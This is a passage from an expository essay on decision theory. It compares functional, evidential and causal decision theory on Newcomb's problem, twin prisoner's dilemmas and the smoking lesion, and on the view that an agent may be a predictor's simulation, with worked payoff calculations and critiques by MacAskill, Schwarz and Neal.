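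A predictor fits the same pattern. Leslie's "Professor Laplace" runs a computer model of him that lives faster than he does. If Leslie takes both boxes, he ensures that the model has already taken both of its model boxes. The professor watched the model do this and so left the real opaque box empty. Leslie's choice is linked to the model's by resemblance, and the model's choice affects the money through ordinary causation. Leslie resembles his double in the same way, so he takes one box for the same reason he would cooperate with the double.

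According to Leslie, an act can ensure other behaviour only if that behaviour has a similar basis, and it can never ensure the basis itself. If one man swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another swallows twenty to kill himself, neither ensures what the other does. If identical twins share genes that incline them to smoke, each twin's smoking ensures the other's, though imperfectly, but it does not ensure that either twin has the genes. Leslie gives little argument for this rule, and FDT is partly an attempt to supply one.

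### Two calculators and one sum

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gave the idea its current form in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent asks which output of that function would be best. A function has only one output for a given input, wherever anyone computes it, so she cannot consistently imagine it returning "cooperate" in her cell and "defect" in her copy's.

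Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can expect 7336 on the other, though no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not connected in this way, because the second would still be pink if the first were green.

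Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case. For example, when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer, what the scribe writes depends on the sum, just as the calculator's answer does. The two systems don't need a common origin, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately. Soares and Levinstein rely on the same notion in the 2020 *Journal of Philosophy* version of their article.

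### What the agent calculates

Let f be the agent's decision function and x everything she takes into account about her problem. The functional score of an act a is

W(a) = Σ P(s | do(f(x) = a)) × u(a, s)

Functional decision theory's score differs from the causal score only in where the agent intervenes. She imagines changing the output of f and whatever depends on it, instead of her physical act and its effects.

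In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the box is full with probability 0.99 if f(x) is set to "one-box" and 0.01 if it is set to "two-box". In the twin dilemma, setting f(x) to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect. The functional scores therefore equal the evidential ones, which are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting in the twin dilemma.

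Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should not switch to two-boxing at the last moment for the extra thousand, even once she is nearly certain that she will one-box and that the box is therefore full. To consider two-boxing, she has to imagine f returning "two-box", and a predictor who understands f would then have left the box empty.

For Death in Damascus, they value survival at $1,000,000 and charge $1,000 for the journey. Wherever f sends the agent, a perfect predictor sends Death too. She should stay at home and save the fare. A causalist who deliberates to a point of balance, as Armendt describes, ends up fleeing with a probability of 49.95%. The theories differ more sharply if someone offers the agent, for $1, a coin whose fall Death cannot foresee:

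| | Functional score | Causal score at the point of balance |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $499,500 |
| Flee | −$1,000 | $499,500 |
| Buy the coin and follow it | $499,499 | $499,499 |

The FDT agent buys the coin. The causalist knows he will die without it, but he declines because his scores treat Death's location as independent of his choice. This is good evidence that something is wrong with those scores. It does not favour FDT over EDT, though, because EDT also recommends buying the coin.

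### Why a gene does not count

FDT and EDT disagree about smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the gene with a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In their graph, an arrow runs from the agent's function to her act, but none runs from the function to the lesion or the cancer. The lesion determines her preferences, and so which function she runs. Changing what that function returns does not change whether she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is therefore the same whether or not she smokes, so an FDT agent smokes because she enjoys it.

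They consider the example a poor one and recommend that philosophers abandon it. It requires the agent to be ignorant of her own preferences, and if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

Defenders of FDT borrow an argument from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper to show that predictors and lesions differ. A causalist would gladly commit to one-boxing before a predictor examines her, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking. This test is less helpful than it looks because it distinguishes cases by when the link to the agent's choice formed, while FDT is supposed to distinguish them by what that link depends on. A causalist also refuses to commit when the predictor used her genes or when her twin already exists, yet FDT recommends cooperating with an exact twin regardless of when it came into being.

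### The same function, or a function about it

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) distinguishes two ways for something to depend on the agent's function. In a twin dilemma, both players run the same function. In a predictive dilemma, the predictor runs a different function, which takes the agent's function as an input.

The agent's act is f(x), where f is her decision procedure and x is her problem. Her twin runs the same procedure on its own problem, x′, so its act is f(x′), which matches hers if f returns the same answer to both problems. The predictor's forecast is g(f, x), where g is his method of working out what f returns. The forecast matches her act if g is accurate, whatever problem the predictor faces himself.

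Yet the graphs that Topper draws for the two dilemmas have the same shape. A node for the agent's function is at the top, with one arrow to her act and another to the twin's act or the forecast, and these two together determine the payoff. Only the strength of the second arrow enters the calculation. In Topper's example, mutual cooperation is worth 7 to each player and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. If the other player matches her 80% of the time, cooperating scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and defecting scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. She should cooperate as long as the other player matches her more than 75% of the time. Her scores would be the same against a predictor who forecasts her act with 80% accuracy and then does what he forecast.

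Unlike the graph, the notation distinguishes the agent's input, x, from the twin's, x′. Offering the twin $500,000 to defect changes x′ and so may change f(x′), but a predictor still has to work out f(x). What the agent sees is also part of her input. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she sees the contents of both boxes before she chooses, and the predictor fills the second box if he expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that box full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even then, because the prediction depended on what f returns when she sees a full second box.

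Suppose instead that the twin moves first and the agent sees that it has cooperated. The twin chose without seeing anything, so they gave f different inputs, and running the same function no longer guarantees that they choose alike. With Lewis's payoffs, she now gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the twin is also a predictor of her reply, it cooperated only because it expected her to do the same, so FDT recommends that she cooperate. If it could not predict her reply, her reply had no bearing on its choice, and FDT recommends that she defect.

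### Which intervention reaches which node

The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues make the comparison more exact. For each ordinary variable, such as a choice or a forecast, the graphs include another node for the rule that produces it. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to her choice, and another runs from her rule to the predictor's rule, which produces the forecast. The choice and the forecast together determine the payoff.

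Under CDT, the agent sets her choice. This cuts the arrow from her rule to her choice, so the change affects the payoff but not the forecast. Under EDT, she treats her choice as evidence about her rule, and therefore about the forecast. Under FDT, she sets the rule, which affects both her choice and the forecast.

There are two ways to draw the twin dilemma. In the physical graph, the source code that the twins share stands at the top, with an arrow to each twin's rule. Setting the agent's rule means altering what her code turns into on her own machine, which leaves the twin alone. In the logical graph, setting it means altering what that code turns into anywhere, so an arrow runs from her rule to the twin's. FDT needs the logical graph to recommend cooperation. Policy-CDT, which has the agent choose her rule but keeps the physical graph, gives a mixed result:

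| Theory | What the agent does to the graph | Does the forecast change? | Does the twin's choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Learns her choice | Yes | Yes |
| CDT | Sets her choice | No | No |
| Policy-CDT | Sets her rule in the physical graph | Yes | No |
| FDT | Sets her rule in the logical graph | Yes | Yes |

An agent who follows policy-CDT one-boxes but defects against her twin. This difference depends on where the causal arrows start, so it isn't a principled reason to treat the predictor and the twin differently. MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor respond to the agent's own rule, while her twin's rule comes from code that they share. If the predictor had read that code before it reached her machine, her rule would not affect his forecast, and policy-CDT would recommend two-boxing. If someone had made the twin by copying her finished rule, her rule would determine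 the twin's, and policy-CDT would recommend cooperating.

### When a near-copy is near enough

Exact copies are rare, so it matters a great deal how FDT handles inexact ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, just as a calculator remains a good guide to a sum even though a cosmic ray might strike its circuits. This analogy fits a copy that computes the same function but sometimes fails, whereas a near-copy may work flawlessly and compute a slightly different function.

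Leslie considers both kinds of imperfection in computer replicas of himself. One replica goes wrong 8% of the time because its power supply is irregular, and another goes wrong equally often because it is crude. He sees no significant difference between them when deciding what to do. With Lewis's payoffs, cooperating with either replica is worth $920,000 and defecting is worth $81,000, if the errors are equally likely whichever way he chooses. Under FDT, the first replica plainly depends on his function, f. The second runs a different function, h, that usually agrees with f. If the diagram has no arrow from f to h, FDT treats the crude replica's choice as fixed and recommends defecting to gain $1,000.

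Inputs raise the same difficulty. Strictly, f(x) and f(x′) are different quantities, even if the inputs differ only in that one twin sits in a blue room and the other in a red one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, asks whether an agent who supposes that f returns something else in her own problem may hold fixed what it returns in a different one. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of its advantages in some other problem. If she always may, an agent in the blue room can't treat the choice of her twin in the red room as depending on her own.

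Topper avoids part of this by letting x include only what is relevant to the problem, which presumably excludes the colour of the walls. For less trivial differences, someone has to decide what is relevant. Watching the two programs isn't enough to decide this, because they can return the same answer for unrelated reasons, as the men with the aspirins do.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, but the same algorithm if people there use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the physical facts do not determine which interpretation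 is correct. Under a sufficiently strange interpretation, some part of the US economy might also be running the agent's algorithm.

The foreign calculator alone is not much of a problem for FDT. Someone who knows the convention can read 7336 off a display of −7336, and a predictor's model works just as well if it prints 0 for "one-box". The economy example is more troublesome. Accepting only readings that someone could write down before knowing the answers would exclude most such cases, but it still wouldn't give a sharp boundary. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, the researcher Abram Demski replied that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella for several theories, and that EDT also runs into trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions. This is a fair point against EDT, but a causalist never has to ask whether two programs are the same.

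### Predictors who read only outward signs

A predictor doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to leave it behind. Neither predictor runs her algorithm or anything like it, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors are like this. Demski suggested to him that supporters of FDT could accept this result. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

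His first example is weaker than he supposes. A participant who knows she is Scottish is in the same position as an agent who knows her type and faces a predictor who reads only types. She learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend two-boxing.

The objection has more force if she cannot see the sign. Suppose the predictor fills the box for people with a certain blood marker, which 82% of one-boxers and 18% of two-boxers have, and she has never been tested for it. Under EDT she should one-box, as in the case where she does not know her type. Under FDT she should take both boxes, because the marker does not depend on what her function returns. This will disappoint anyone drawn to one-boxing by the predictor's record, but the same reasoning allows her to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

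MacAskill also objects that FDT gives too much weight to small differences. Suppose that a physical condition makes people one-box and also, by some mechanism, puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that a person checks for the condition and fills the box if it is present. MacAskill presumes that a supporter of FDT would switch to one-boxing, which seems arbitrary. But the supporter need not switch, because someone who only checks for a condition is not working out what the supporter's decision function returns.

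An objection based on a gradual series of predictors is harder to dismiss. The first predictor checks a blood marker, the next adds a personality test, another adds notes on how the agent argues, and the last runs a full simulation. Somewhere along the series, FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing. Leslie thinks that quasi-causation comes in degrees, and subjunctive dependence might too. The predictor that uses the blood marker is 64 percentage points more likely to fill the box for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. Suppose a share k of that gap depended on the agent's decision function, though nobody has said how to measure k. One-boxing would then gain her $640,000 × k and cost her $1,000, so she should one-box once k passed about 0.16%. FDT's scores for her options would change smoothly along the series, but her choice would still flip at some point, as it does under EDT.

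Even the nationality predictor might have a little of this dependence. If he learned about Scots by watching her near-twins, earlier participants who reasoned as she does, then a different output from the function they share with her would have led him to record different choices and perhaps form a different rule.

### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's main complaint is that the agent has to imagine a function returning an output that is mathematically impossible. If f returns "one-box" for input x, then "f returns two-box for x" is mathematically false, like a wrong sum. Anything can be proved from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to assign probabilities under such a supposition.

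Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that the agent needs only to answer narrow questions about who is predicting her. This is reassuring while she does not know what f returns, but less so if she can work that out before she finishes choosing.

Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes here. This seems to be enough when a predictor has examined her, since he would have seen a different kind of agent. But a change in her alone would not obviously change a twin who already exists, so the impossible supposition is needed mainly for the twin.

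Running the same procedure and being modelled by another can each also lead FDT to recommend a choice that looks terrible to the person making it. In MacAskill's example, which involves a predictor, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left because she predicted the agent would take Right, and wrote a note explaining this. FDT recommends Left. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left would cost a trillionth of a dollar on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Demski defends the choice by arguing that the probabilities in the story should govern the whole policy. MacAskill thinks no sensible theory would recommend the bomb to someone who knows exactly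 what each box holds.

Schwarz's case involves a father instead of a predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 4 and never existing 0, and there is a 90% chance that his father did whatever FDT recommends. If FDT recommends having children, the man's expected value is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If it recommends having none, his expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1. FDT therefore recommends having children, and the man who follows it is miserable, although he already exists and could have had a happy life. A commenter objected that the story would contradict itself if every father in the line were certain to choose as his son does. Schwarz replied that he had a fallible match in mind, and the example is consistent on that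 reading.

Both cases arise because the agent keeps giving weight to possibilities she has ruled out, on the grounds that her function's output would have made them more or less likely. Whether this is wise depends on whether one judges the choice from before or after the evidence came in. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a later forum post, describes the debate as at an impasse over such intuitions.

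Schwarz would instead build an agent who follows CDT but cares about other people. If she values her twin's money as much as her own, she will give up $1,000 to provide the twin with $1,000,000, whatever the twin does. In Newcomb's problem, leaving the $1,000 helps nobody, so she takes both boxes. She treats twins and predictors differently because she has a stake in the twin's welfare. This doesn't help a selfish agent who faces a copy of herself, and Schwarz thinks that she should defect.

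### Who draws the arrows

An EDT agent can estimate her probabilities by watching similar people choose, and a CDT agent can, in principle, learn from an experiment that assigns choices at random. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover the logical arrows that FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an evidential theory that chooses whole rules instead of acts would probably work as well as FDT without needing these arrows, but it would need another way to handle the smoking case.

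FDT gives a principled reason to treat an exact copy and a perfect simulator alike, since both reach their answers by computing the agent's own function on her own problem. It also gives a principled reason to treat a twin differently from a predictor when the twin has different incentives or information. It gives no such guidance for near-copies or for predictors who rely on hidden signs. In those cases, whoever draws the graph has to decide whether the dependence exists, and the calculation only works out the consequences of that decision.

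## The view that you may be the predictor's simulation

An agent who is unsure whether she is the predictor's simulation can have an ordinary causal reason to one-box that doesn't rely on FDT's logical arrows. Suppose the predictor forecasts her choice by running a detailed simulation of her. The simulation sees two boxes, has her memories and believes that it is about to choose, so she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the person in the room. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the real box, and her choice will cause him to fill it or leave it empty.

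The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (Aaronson 2005), and the statistician Radford Neal then made it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006). In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds it strange that Lewis and others wrote about simulating the agent without noticing that she might be the simulation.

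### Does a predictor need a copy?

Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the agent, because she can base her choice on anything she likes. In his example, she recalls a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in the words, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor has to reproduce the memory to forecast that choice. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete" because anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about her. He also defines a person as anything that suffices to predict her behaviour, so the predictor's model is a copy of her by definition.

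A reader of the blog objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes she will take, and that this may involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she could still bring any feeling or memory she chose into the decision. The reader then pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. This is a good objection, because the people Aaronson's argument persuades are among the easiest to predict without a simulation, so they have less reason to think they might be in one.

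Neal makes the narrower claim that only near-perfect prediction requires a simulation. To be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor has to correctly predict even people whose choice depends on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of, so a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. If simulations were not conscious, the agent would know that she was not one, and on Neal's view she should take both boxes.

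A less accurate predictor can rely on statistics. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time because he has seen church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Nobody there has reason to think she is a simulation, so Neal recommends two-boxing. He concludes that CDT is right about both kinds of predictor. He thinks one-boxing appeals to people mainly when they imagine a nearly infallible predictor, and that CDT also recommends it in that case.

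Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being this well, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain. A computer program is easy to duplicate, along with everything it perceives, but Neal sets aside cases where the participant is a program, partly because it is unclear whether a conscious program and its duplicate would be two conscious beings or one.

### The causal calculation

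The amounts below are what the real agent receives. "Her counterpart" means the simulation if she is real and the real agent if she is the simulation.

| | Her counterpart one-boxes | Her counterpart two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She is real and one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She is real and two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| She is the simulation and one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She is the simulation and two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

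If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 whatever the real agent goes on to do. Neither act dominates, so a causalist has to weigh the two possibilities. If she thinks them equally likely, then

U(one-box) − U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

In fact she should one-box as long as she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

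The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this sum because CDT counts only what the agent's own act causes. Neal shows that EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000 times the accuracy, since one-boxing is also evidence that her counterpart one-boxes. For a perfect predictor, this is twice the CDT figure. An FDT agent treats her choice as settling both the forecast and what she takes from the room, whereas the CDT agent here settles only one of them and doesn't know which.

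### Why would a simulation want the money?

The calculation assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to be rich, even though the simulation will never spend any of the money and the predictor will presumably switch it off once it has chosen. Suppose the agent would not care about the real person's winnings if she learned that she was the simulation. Then only the possibility that she is real matters to her, and Neal accepts that CDT recommends two-boxing.

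In 2006 Neal supposed that the simulation sympathised with the real person, or that the agent had always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson told a reader that the simulation aims at the real person's earnings "by assumption". Neal now argues that it would be bizarre for the simulation to be indifferent to the real agent, since it thinks almost exactly as she does and is never sure that it isn't her. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembled her, would have no reason to care about her own future.

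This last argument is weak. An egoist can say that she cares about her future self because that person will develop from her, and the original did not develop from the simulation. But the simulation needs very little sympathy for the original. If she values each dollar the original receives at more than a tenth of a cent, the possible gain of $1,000,000 still outweighs the possible loss of $1,000.

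### A predictor who only sometimes simulates

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a predictor who is 75% accurate. He tosses a coin. On tails he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes, so he is always right. On heads he runs no simulation and fills the box at random, so he is right half the time. The agent does not see the coin and has to judge how likely it is that she is in a simulation.

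The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000, has the same structure. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake in either case and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

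These are examples of self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which of several possible individuals or moments one is. In the predictor's case there are three possibilities:

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is real | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and she is real | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and she is the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With halfing, one-boxing's advantage over two-boxing under CDT is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250. With thirding, it is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. One-boxing is also better ex ante, at $750,000 compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

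With other payoffs, the choice between halfing and thirding can change the decision. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. The ex ante value of one-boxing is still $750,000, while two-boxing is now worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000.

| Transparent box | CDT with halfing | CDT with thirding | Ex ante difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | One-box, by $249,250 | One-box, by $332,667 | One-box, by $499,000 |
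| $400,000 | Two-box, by $50,000 | One-box, by $66,667 | One-box, by $100,000 |

Thirding always agrees with the ex ante comparison in this example, because an average of 1.5 individuals face the choice (one on heads and two on tails), and the advantage a thirder calculates for one-boxing, multiplied by 1.5, equals the ex ante difference. Halfing gives too little weight to the possibility that you are the simulation, and so to the good that one-boxing might do.

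An evidentialist has the opposite problem. She already treats her act as evidence of what her simulation does, so if she also becomes a thirder, she counts the simulation twice. With $600,000 in the transparent box, two-boxing is better ex ante by $100,000, and EDT with halfing favors it by exactly that amount. EDT with thirding instead favors one-boxing by about $66,667. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies a general version of combining EDT with a form of halfing.

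### Twins with different shoes

The simulation argument works only if the agent can't tell which individual she is, and twins usually have some way to tell. Suppose two exact copies play Lewis's version of the dilemma, one in red shoes and the other in blue. The colour doesn't affect their reasoning, so they still choose alike. But the twin who sees red shoes on her feet knows which twin she is, so under CDT she should defect as usual, and so should the twin in blue. Cooper and colleagues mention differently coloured shoes as a case in which uncertainty about which individual one is cannot lead a causalist to the ex ante optimal policy.

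Suppose the twins' shoes match, and neither twin can tell which one she is. If the agent wants a particular twin to be rich, the simulation argument works as before. Cooperating costs that twin $1,000 if the agent is that twin and gains her $1,000,000 if the agent is the other one, so CDT favours cooperating by $499,500 at even odds. But a selfish twin wants the money for herself, whichever twin she is. Defecting gets her an extra $1,000 in either cell, so she should defect even if she doesn't know which cell she is in. This complication doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem because the simulation has no prize of its own.

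The argument does not apply to every predictor who runs a simulation, either. If the agent knows that the predictor's simulations always see a green wall, and she sees a white one, she knows that she is real, so under CDT she should take both boxes. His forecasts are as accurate as before, as long as the colour does not affect anyone's choice.

Neal recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. His prisoners are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who each have the chance to divert a payment meant for the other. Sue's choice may be fair evidence of what Alice will do, but it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type, so nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular. Neal also stipulates that neither woman cares about the other. If Alice valued each dollar of Sue's at more than a tenth of a cent, cooperating would be her best choice under CDT, and the simulation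 needs the same amount of sympathy. Assuming sympathy in one case and ruling it out in the other requires a reason, and Neal's best one is that the simulation thinks it may be the real person, whereas Alice knows that she isn't Sue.

### Treating every dependant as someone the agent might be

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the right self-locating beliefs could lead a causalist to the ex ante optimal policy in Newcomb-like problems generally. Under their most general proposal, Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), the agent treats each dependant as someone she might be, even if it runs no simulation of her. The real agent is also a dependant, since she acts on her own policy.

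GGT describes each dependant with two quantities. Its weight, ρ, measures how strongly the dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Its transformation function, τ, translates her act into the dependant's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, τ(one-box) is the probability that the predictor fills the box, supposing she is the predictor and "one-boxes".

To define them in a problem with two acts, suppose her policy is p and she shifts it a small fraction ε of the way towards an act a. The dependant's policy then moves from F(p) to approximately

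F(p) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(p))

where the error shrinks faster than ε. In words, the dependant moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate at which she moves towards a. The weight cannot be negative, and τ(a) has to be a genuine probability. Both may depend on p. Let n be the number of times she expects the dependant to act. Her credence that she is that dependant is

(ρ × n) ÷ (the sum of ρ × n over all the dependants)

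If every dependant is an exact copy with a weight of 1, this is ordinary thirding.

Take the 75% predictor again, with $1,000 in the transparent box, and suppose the agent expects to one-box for certain. The real agent has a weight of 1. For the predictor, several weights fit the definition, each with its own transformation function:

| Predictor's weight | Her credence that she is the predictor | Chance that he fills the box if she one-boxes | Chance if she two-boxes | CDT's advantage for one-boxing |
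|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.75 | 0 | $299,400 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | $249,500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | $166,333 |

In the middle row, for example, the advantage is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000. A higher weight makes her more confident that she is the predictor but reduces the effect of her act if she is. Multiplying each advantage by the combined weight of the predictor and the real agent gives $499,000 in every row, which is again the ex ante difference.

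The main theorem generalises this result. It requires every dependence function to be differentiable, which roughly means smooth, with no jumps or corners. CDT with GGT then accepts a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value. In symbols, if V(π) is the ex ante value of policy π, and D(a) is the rate at which V changes as the policy moves from π towards a, the condition is

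D(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

"Accepts" here means that the policy is ratifiable.

The theorem holds because GGT sets her credences in proportion to the effects of a small shift. Such a shift changes each dependant's behaviour in proportion to its weight, and changes the ex ante value in proportion to how often the dependant acts. CDT's advantage for an act therefore equals D(a) divided by a positive number, so it always has the same sign as D(a).

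Every ex ante optimal policy passes this test, because if a small shift raised its value, it would not be optimal. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997 for problems in which all the dependants are exact copies. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) proves a similar result. UDT is updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that is best ex ante, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.

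### Bad policies that pass

The test covers only small shifts, so it can also accept policies that are far from optimal. Taylor notes that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be optimal.

Neal's example of a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice shows how bad the accepted policies can be. Suppose the agent is certain she will two-box. If she is one of the simulations, which has probability 3/4, the other two will both two-box, so her choice cannot change the prediction. If she is real, which has probability 1/4, one-boxing would lose her $1,000. CDT therefore favours two-boxing by an expected $250 and accepts the policy, even though it yields only $1,000.

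In general, if each individual one-boxes with probability p, CDT's advantage for one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

where 2p(1 − p) is the chance that the other two simulations disagree, so that hers decides the forecast. A mixed policy passes when this expression is zero:

| Chance of one-boxing | Ex ante value | Does CDT accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | Yes |
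| About 0.00017 | $999.92 | Yes |
| About 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | No |

The second policy in the table is the worst available. It passes because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Certain one-boxing fails because her vote would not matter then either, and the best policy, which two-boxes very occasionally, is worth eight cents more than certain one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues also find that the worst policy is one of those CDT accepts in their example of Dorothea and her twice-woken twin Theodora.

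With a single simulation the difficulty does not arise, since her vote always counts and only one-boxing with certainty passes. With three, the simulation argument gives a causalist a reason to keep one-boxing if she already expects to, or very nearly so. If she expects to two-box, it gives her no reason to change, because her simulations would have to change their minds with her, and under CDT she considers only one individual's act at a time.

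### Where no beliefs are enough

The theorem also requires the dependants to randomise independently of one another and the dependence function to be smooth. The smoothness requirement matters because some dependence functions jump, and Cooper and colleagues prove that self-locating beliefs cannot always help a causalist with those.

They require a reasonable theory of such beliefs to meet two conditions. It must be "faithful", which means that if an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, she gives some credence to being that copy and thinks that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it. It must also not be "fanciful", as it would be if she gave any credence to being in a situation that could not arise under her policy. GGT meets both conditions.

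In the counterexample, an agent chooses whether to drink a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if he foresaw any chance that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. If she drinks with probability p > 0, her expected value is −100 × p, so her best policy is never to drink. Here F(p), the probability that the predictor poisons the wine, is 0 when p is 0 and 1 for every larger p.

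Suppose she expects never to drink. She might be the predictor, but then her act makes no difference, since nobody is going to drink the wine. Or she might be the person holding the bottle, in which case the wine is not poisoned, because the predictor foresaw that she would leave it alone. Under a theory that is not fanciful, she cannot suppose otherwise, so drinking is worth 1 and not drinking is worth 0. Under a faithful theory, she has some credence that she is this person, so according to CDT she should drink. The only optimal policy is therefore not ratifiable, whatever her credences are.

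Even where the mathematics works, it is also unclear what it could mean for the agent to suspect that she is the predictor if that predictor never simulates anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whom she identifies with should perhaps depend only on behaviour, so that anything sure to act exactly as she does counts as a copy of her. This resembles Aaronson's definition of a person. The suggestion is somewhat plausible for a predictor who follows her reasoning step by step, but hardly plausible for one who predicts her choice by looking up her bowling scores.

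The case of the twins with coloured shoes strengthens this doubt. GGT can recommend cooperation only if an agent who sees that her shoes are red gives some credence to being the twin in blue. An agent's credences also depend on which weights she uses. In the table for the 75% predictor, she may be 40%, 50% or 67% confident that she is the predictor, and no evidence favours one figure over another. An ordinary belief about who one is cannot be varied this freely. It seems better to regard these credences as a way of making CDT's calculation agree with the ex ante one.

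Read this way, GGT gives a causalist little reason to change her mind. The theorem covers any smooth dependence, whatever produces it, so it also applies to the smoking gene if the agent's policy is evidence about whether she has it. She would then have to treat the gene as something she might be, and might give up smoking to "cause" herself not to have it. Causalists adopted their theory largely to avoid that conclusion. They can resist it by insisting that the agent identify only with beings who might be having her thoughts, but then the argument for one-boxing covers only predictors who run conscious simulations that she can't tell apart from herself.

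## How noise and randomisation change the best choice

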